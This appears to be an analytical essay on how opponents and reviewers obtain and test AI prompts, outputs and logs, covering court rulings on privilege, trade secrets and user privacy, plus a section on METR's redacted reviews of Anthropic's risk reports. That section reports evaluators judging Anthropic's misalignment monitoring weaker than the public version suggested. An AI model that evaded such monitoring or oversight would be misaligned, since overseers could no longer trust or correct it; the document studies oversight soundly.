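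The method assumes that the conclusion does not depend on tiny differences in these estimates. In the example it does, since raising each estimate from 99.9% to 99.99% raises the chance that all the claims are true from 37% to about 90%. Few people could defend such a precise estimate for the reading of an email or a contract clause. An opponent can instead measure the error rate by checking a random sample. If 2 of 100 sampled readings are wrong, the full 1,000 probably contain around 20 errors. That many errors would defeat a conclusion that needs every reading to be right, but perhaps not one that needs only most of them to be right.

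## Who may see the record: privilege, trade secrets and privacy

An opponent who wants to sample a model's readings or rerun its prompts must first obtain them, and the holder may have a lawful reason to refuse. A lawyer's prompts can reveal legal strategy, a company's logs can reveal how its product works, and a chat history can contain private information about people unconnected to the dispute. Courts often settle such objections by releasing only part of the record or by issuing a protective order, which limits who may read the material and what they may do with it.

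### Prompts written by a lawyer

In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a group of authors sued OpenAI for copyright infringement. Their lawyers had questioned ChatGPT and attached some of the exchanges to the complaint. OpenAI asked for the account settings and for the exchanges that had not produced the authors' "preferred, cherry-picked" results, according to Duane Morris (2024). In June 2024 a magistrate judge ordered the authors to produce both.

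The authors claimed work-product protection, which US law gives to material prepared for a lawsuit. Courts distinguish fact work product, such as a list of test results, from opinion work product, which contains a lawyer's impressions and theories and is almost impossible for an opponent to get. The magistrate judge had treated the settings and failed attempts as fact work product. eDiscovery Today's *Motion for Relief in Prompts and Outputs* (2024) recounts that District Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín treated them as opinion work product, because the prompts contained the lawyers' "mental impressions and opinions about how to interrogate ChatGPT". A party that discloses some of its fact work product can lose protection for the rest on the same subject, but the loss is narrower for opinion work product. McGuireWoods (2024) explains that the authors therefore had to hand over the prompts they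 relied on in the complaint but could withhold the others.

Her reasoning is persuasive for the wording of a prompt, because a lawyer who asks a model to find the weakest point in a client's contract reveals where the lawyer thinks that point might be. It is less persuasive for a temperature setting or the number of attempts, which reveal little about a legal theory.

Anthropic made a complaint about cherry-picking similar to OpenAI's when music publishers sued it over song lyrics. *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), an order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, records that the publishers had produced all the exchanges with Claude they had relied on, about 4,659. Anthropic also wanted the exchanges they had not relied on. It argued that the publishers' claim that Claude infringed easily and on a massive scale would fail if each success had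 taken "hundreds of unsuccessful attempts". Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen agreed with *Tremblay* that failed prompts and their settings are work product. She refused the request because she found it too broad, whether they were fact or opinion work product. She wrote that the publishers had so far cited their exchanges only as examples of infringement, and that a waiver should go no further than fairness to the other side requires. She left Anthropic free to ask later for specific facts behind specific claims.

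The distinction is sound because one exchange is enough to show that a model can produce a lyric, however many failures came before it, but showing that it does so easily requires knowing the number of attempts. If all 4,659 exchanges were successes and the publishers had tried 5,000 times, the success rate would be 93%, and if they had tried 500,000 times, it would be under 1%. Disclosing the number of attempts would settle most of the question of ease without revealing the lawyers' wording. Anthropic could also run each disclosed prompt many times on the same version of Claude and measure how often it works, though that would not reveal how many other prompts the lawyers had abandoned.

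### Prompts written by a client

Clients who consult a chatbot on their own have had less protection. Bradley Heppner, an executive charged with defrauding investors of more than $150 million, used Claude to prepare reports on his possible defence after learning he was the target of an investigation. FBI agents later seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges. His lawyers claimed privilege, and the government agreed not to read the documents until the judge ruled. In February 2026, the judge rejected the claim in *United States v. Heppner* (Rakoff, 2026).

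Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of getting legal advice. Rakoff found that Claude is not a lawyer. He also found that the exchanges were not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to train on them and to disclose them to third parties, including regulators. Rakoff held that Heppner had lost any privilege over information from his lawyers by sharing it with Claude. The work-product claim failed because nobody had told Heppner to use Claude and the documents did not reflect his lawyers' strategy when he made them.

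Heppner's side reasonably argued that he was doing what clients have always done when they make notes for a meeting with their lawyer. Rakoff answered that Heppner had first shown the equivalent of those notes to somebody else. That answer depends heavily on the privacy policy. In the Connecticut case, the environmental group told the court that its expert's team had used a private environment where other customers could not see the prompts and nobody used them to improve the models. A client on similar terms would have a better claim to confidentiality, but would still have to explain how a conversation with software counts as a conversation with a lawyer.

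One piece of Rakoff's evidence that Heppner had not sought legal advice from Claude is weak. When the government asked Claude whether it could give legal advice, Claude replied that it was not a lawyer and recommended consulting one. Rakoff cited this reply, but it came from a separate exchange and is poor evidence of what Heppner wanted from Claude months earlier. Heppner's own prompts would have been better evidence, but prosecutors had agreed not to read them.

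Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026) objects to commentary that takes the decision to mean any use of AI destroys privilege. Rakoff wrote that if the lawyers had directed Heppner to use Claude, it might arguably have counted as their agent. He also disagreed openly with *Shih v. Petal Card* (2021), a decision from his own district in which a magistrate judge protected material that a party had prepared without a lawyer's direction. AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* lists *Warner v. Gilbarco* as a ruling that protected AI-assisted work product. Other courts may therefore decide similar cases differently.

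If courts adopt Rakoff's suggestion about directed use, an opponent's access to a client's chatbot record could depend on whether the client's lawyer had told the client to use the chatbot. Two clients might type the same question into the same chatbot, and only the one whose lawyer had emailed an instruction to do so would have an argument for keeping the answer secret.

### Prompts written by a testifying expert

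A testifying expert has the weakest claim to secrecy because she asks the court to rely on her reasoning. The order in the Connecticut case treats the expert's prompts as part of her method. Greenberg Traurig points out that whether an expert broke a protective order by putting confidential documents into an AI tool is a separate question from whether the opponent may see the prompts.

| Who wrote the prompt | Position in US courts so far | What can change it |
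|---|---|---|
| A lawyer | Protected as work product in *Tremblay* and *Concord* | Relying on an exchange in court opens that exchange, and perhaps related facts |
| A client acting alone | Unprotected in *Heppner*, though other judges have taken a broader view of work product | A lawyer's direction, and perhaps a more private service |
| A testifying expert | Open to the opponent under the Connecticut order, which was still on hold in July 2026 | A clear agreement between the parties, or the federal protection for expert drafts |

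Inside Class Actions (2026) concludes from the early cases that access depends on whether prompts and outputs are a lawyer's work product. This gives lawyers a reason to run prompts themselves instead of leaving them to the expert. If a lawyer runs forty prompts and gives the expert one answer, the expert has only one exchange to disclose, and the lawyer has a good claim to withhold the other thirty-nine. *Tremblay* does not prevent an opponent from asking the expert under oath where the answer came from and whether she knows how many others there were. If she does not know, a judge may give her opinion less weight.

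A party that withholds documents as privileged usually has to list them in a privilege log. Heppner's lawyers did so with the Claude documents. For AI exchanges, an entry could give the date, the author, the model and the number of prompts. If thirty-nine exchanges were withheld, the opponent would know how many there were without being able to read them, and could use the number to judge how much to allow for selective disclosure.

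### Trade secrets and what source code shows

Companies say that disclosure would help their rivals, and sometimes they are right. In *Concord*, the publishers challenged Anthropic for marking whole categories of material "attorneys' eyes only", a label that keeps documents from the opposing party itself. Van Keulen kept the label on two training datasets, because Anthropic had never said publicly that it used them, and on detailed counts of users' queries. Anthropic had to move its less detailed statistics, and the prompts and outputs, to an ordinary "confidential" tier.

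The tiers answer much of the objection about rivals, because a publisher's lawyers do not build language models. But they also disadvantage the opponent. A songwriter might immediately recognise an altered version of her own lyric, but she cannot check a record that only her lawyers may read. The publishers complained that even the lower tier made it harder to quote exchanges in public filings. People outside the lawsuit see none of the record, so a critical reviewer or the next claimant has to start over.

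Source code is the trade secret that opponents of forensic software have asked for most often, as they did with Cybercheck in Ohio. A conventional program's code contains the rules that turn inputs into a result, so an expert can find, for example, the line that discards peaks below a threshold and ask who chose that threshold.

A learned model is different, because the code that runs it mostly tells a computer how to multiply the input by the model's weights, and would look much the same for a good model and a bad one. What the model does with a contract clause depends on billions of unlabelled numbers, and nobody can read through them to find out why it classed the clause as ambiguous. The code around the model is more useful to read. It can show that the product cuts documents off after a certain length, adds hidden instructions, searches only some of the files or sends some requests to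 a cheaper model. An opponent who suspects one of these faults has good reason to ask for that part of the code, but an opponent who doubts the model's answers learns more by running the model.

### What a reviewer may see and the public may not

Outside a lawsuit, normally no judge can order disclosure, and companies choose their own reviewers. Anthropic publishes redacted reports on the risks from its models and has let METR read fuller versions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that publishing everything would help malicious actors and reveal commercially sensitive facts, such as details of its computing and training. It proposes instead that outside evaluators get deep access and publish reasoned conclusions.

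METR's October review shows how much the difference can matter. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of the August report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low, mainly because of the models' limited abilities. But examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader could have checked every sentence in the public version and still overestimated the monitoring.

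Anthropic could have vetoed that review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. In November, it made much heavier redactions to METR's eleven-week study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR had secured the right to say that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

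Such a table helps readers know where the argument rests on evidence they cannot see, but it does not let them test the argument. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A second, less sympathetic reader is most useful when the evidence is ambiguous in this way.

A smaller example shows how a summary can mislead without containing a false statement. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public report in August said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and described it as more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. Someone who read only the public sentence would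 have thought the question was settled when it was close. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

How much readers should trust the reviewer is disputed. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, close social ties to people at AI companies, and only the authority that Anthropic chooses to give it. Gyges adds that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. METR has disclosed these ties and acknowledged softer pressures too. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that in that pilot project METR set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions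 and sometimes dropped an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment. METR wants clearer standards for what assessors and the public get to see.

The later reviews count somewhat against Gyges, who wrote in September, because METR went on to publish conclusions that Anthropic probably disliked. The point about authority still stands. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the redactions as necessary for getting any report, and suggests that Congress should subpoena the full version. A subpoena would put the evidence before people the company did not choose.

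### Privacy and five million conversations

The publishers in *Concord* also wanted to know how ordinary people used Claude to get song lyrics. Their request covered the conversations of users who were not parties to the lawsuit and had no lawyer representing them in it. Van Keulen ordered a random sample, and the two sides argued about its size.

They agreed on a confidence level of 95%, which corresponds to z = 1.96 in the formula below, and on an expected share of relevant exchanges of p = 0.00006, or six in every 100,000. They disagreed about the margin of error e, here a percentage of the share itself. The standard formula for the sample size is

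n = z²(1 − p) / (p × e²).

Anthropic's proposed 25% margin of error would require a sample of about 1 million exchanges, and the publishers' proposed 5% would require about 25.6 million. Van Keulen chose roughly 11.3%, which requires 5 million. A sample of that size should contain about 300 relevant exchanges, give or take 34.

She had half of them drawn from the 27 days before the lawsuit and half from the 156 days after it began, so the two periods can be compared, each with a margin of error of about 16%. A single figure for the whole time has to give the later half more weight because it covers a much longer period.

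She let Anthropic mark all 5 million exchanges confidential because she considered it "impractical if not impossible" to remove personal details from them one by one. If either side later wants to keep a particular exchange out of the public court file, it must meet a separate, stricter test.

Judges disagree about how much of a privacy interest users have in their AI conversations. Van Keulen's court had recognised that Claude's users "have a privacy interest at stake". In January 2026, a New York court took a narrower view in the copyright litigation against OpenAI. According to Rakoff's summary of its order, users have no substantial privacy interest in conversations that they voluntarily disclosed to an AI platform and that the platform keeps in the normal course of business. Rakoff relied on this in ruling against Heppner.

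That reasoning is weaker when a user pastes in a colleague's medical letter, because only the user chose to disclose it. It also hardly applies to a conversation that the user deleted and the company would have erased if not for a lawsuit. In both situations, it seems a court should at least require a protective order and the removal of names.

A random sample of sessions can show how often a product does something, but it is nearly useless for contesting one expert's conclusion because it is very unlikely to include that expert's session. The opponent instead needs the records of the expert's account for a particular period, and this narrower request raises a smaller privacy problem. If the expert also used the account for her tax return and holiday plans, a neutral person can remove those exchanges and list what was removed.

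### What an opponent can still test

With redaction or a protective order, the company hands over documents. Alternatively, a neutral expert can read the documents and report on them. A court could also order supervised query access, which lets the opponent send inputs to the working system and get the outputs while the weights and code stay with the company. The table compares these arrangements across the four kinds of challenge an opponent can make.

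| Arrangement | Check against sources | Rerun | Change one part | Show steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redacted record | Only where the source survives | Not if any of the context is missing | Same difficulty as a rerun | Only if the abandoned attempts survive |
| Full record under a protective order | Yes, for the people admitted | Yes, if the model is still available | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, though perhaps not in public |
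| Neutral expert | The expert can, and the opponent gets the conclusion | The expert can | Only the changes somebody thinks to request | Only if the expert gets the whole log |
| Supervised query access | No | Yes, if the opponent has the original prompt and files | Yes | No, because past attempts are not in the live system |

Query access and a protective order complement each other. Redaction does the most damage to reruns. Blacking out one sentence of a prompt may protect a client's name without disadvantaging the opponent, but if the sentence was "our client needs this clause to be ambiguous", the opponent will be rerunning a materially different prompt. Replacing a name with an invented one is safer than blacking it out, because the prompt still runs and both sides can check on a few examples that the substitution doesn't change the answer.

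A company that supervises its opponent's queries learns what the opponent is looking for, and under *Tremblay* those queries would be the opposing lawyers' opinion work product. Someone other than the company's legal team should therefore run the system and keep the query log. The opponent should still have to disclose all the results if it relies on any of them.

### Cost, and the temptation to keep nothing

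Deep access takes a lot of staff time. METR's November assessment took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, and about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is around half a year of one person's work, on a question about an entire company. Most disputes over an expert's use of AI are far smaller. At two minutes a page, a lawyer could read the 350 pages of ChatGPT logs in the Houston case in about twelve hours. This is relevant when a party asks to be excused because its records are voluminous, as the New South Wales rule allows. Greenberg Traurig advises lawyers to ask about the tool, the task, the inputs and the surviving records, and expects this to work better than a demand for everything.

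The harder objection is that people will stop making records if they expect to hand them over. This has happened before with American experts' drafts and with Draft One, which Axon designed to discard first drafts.

Whether experts keep their AI logs depends on the penalty for a missing log. Suppose one damaging exchange would cost an expert's side $1 million, and failing to produce a log would cost it $200,000 in penalties and lost credibility. An expert who sees a 5% chance that her log contains such an exchange expects to lose $50,000 by keeping it, so she keeps it. One who sees a 60% chance expects to lose $600,000, so she is better off deleting it. Because only the second expert deletes her log, the opponent can treat a missing log as evidence, which would be impossible if there were no penalty and both deleted theirs. The penalty needs an exception for honest accidents, or it will fall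 on people whose software never saved the exchanges.

Protecting lawyers' prompts also helps preserve the record. A lawyer who knows the other side can't see her failed prompts has no reason to delete them. If the case later depends on how many there were, as the publishers' case against Anthropic might, the court can still find out.
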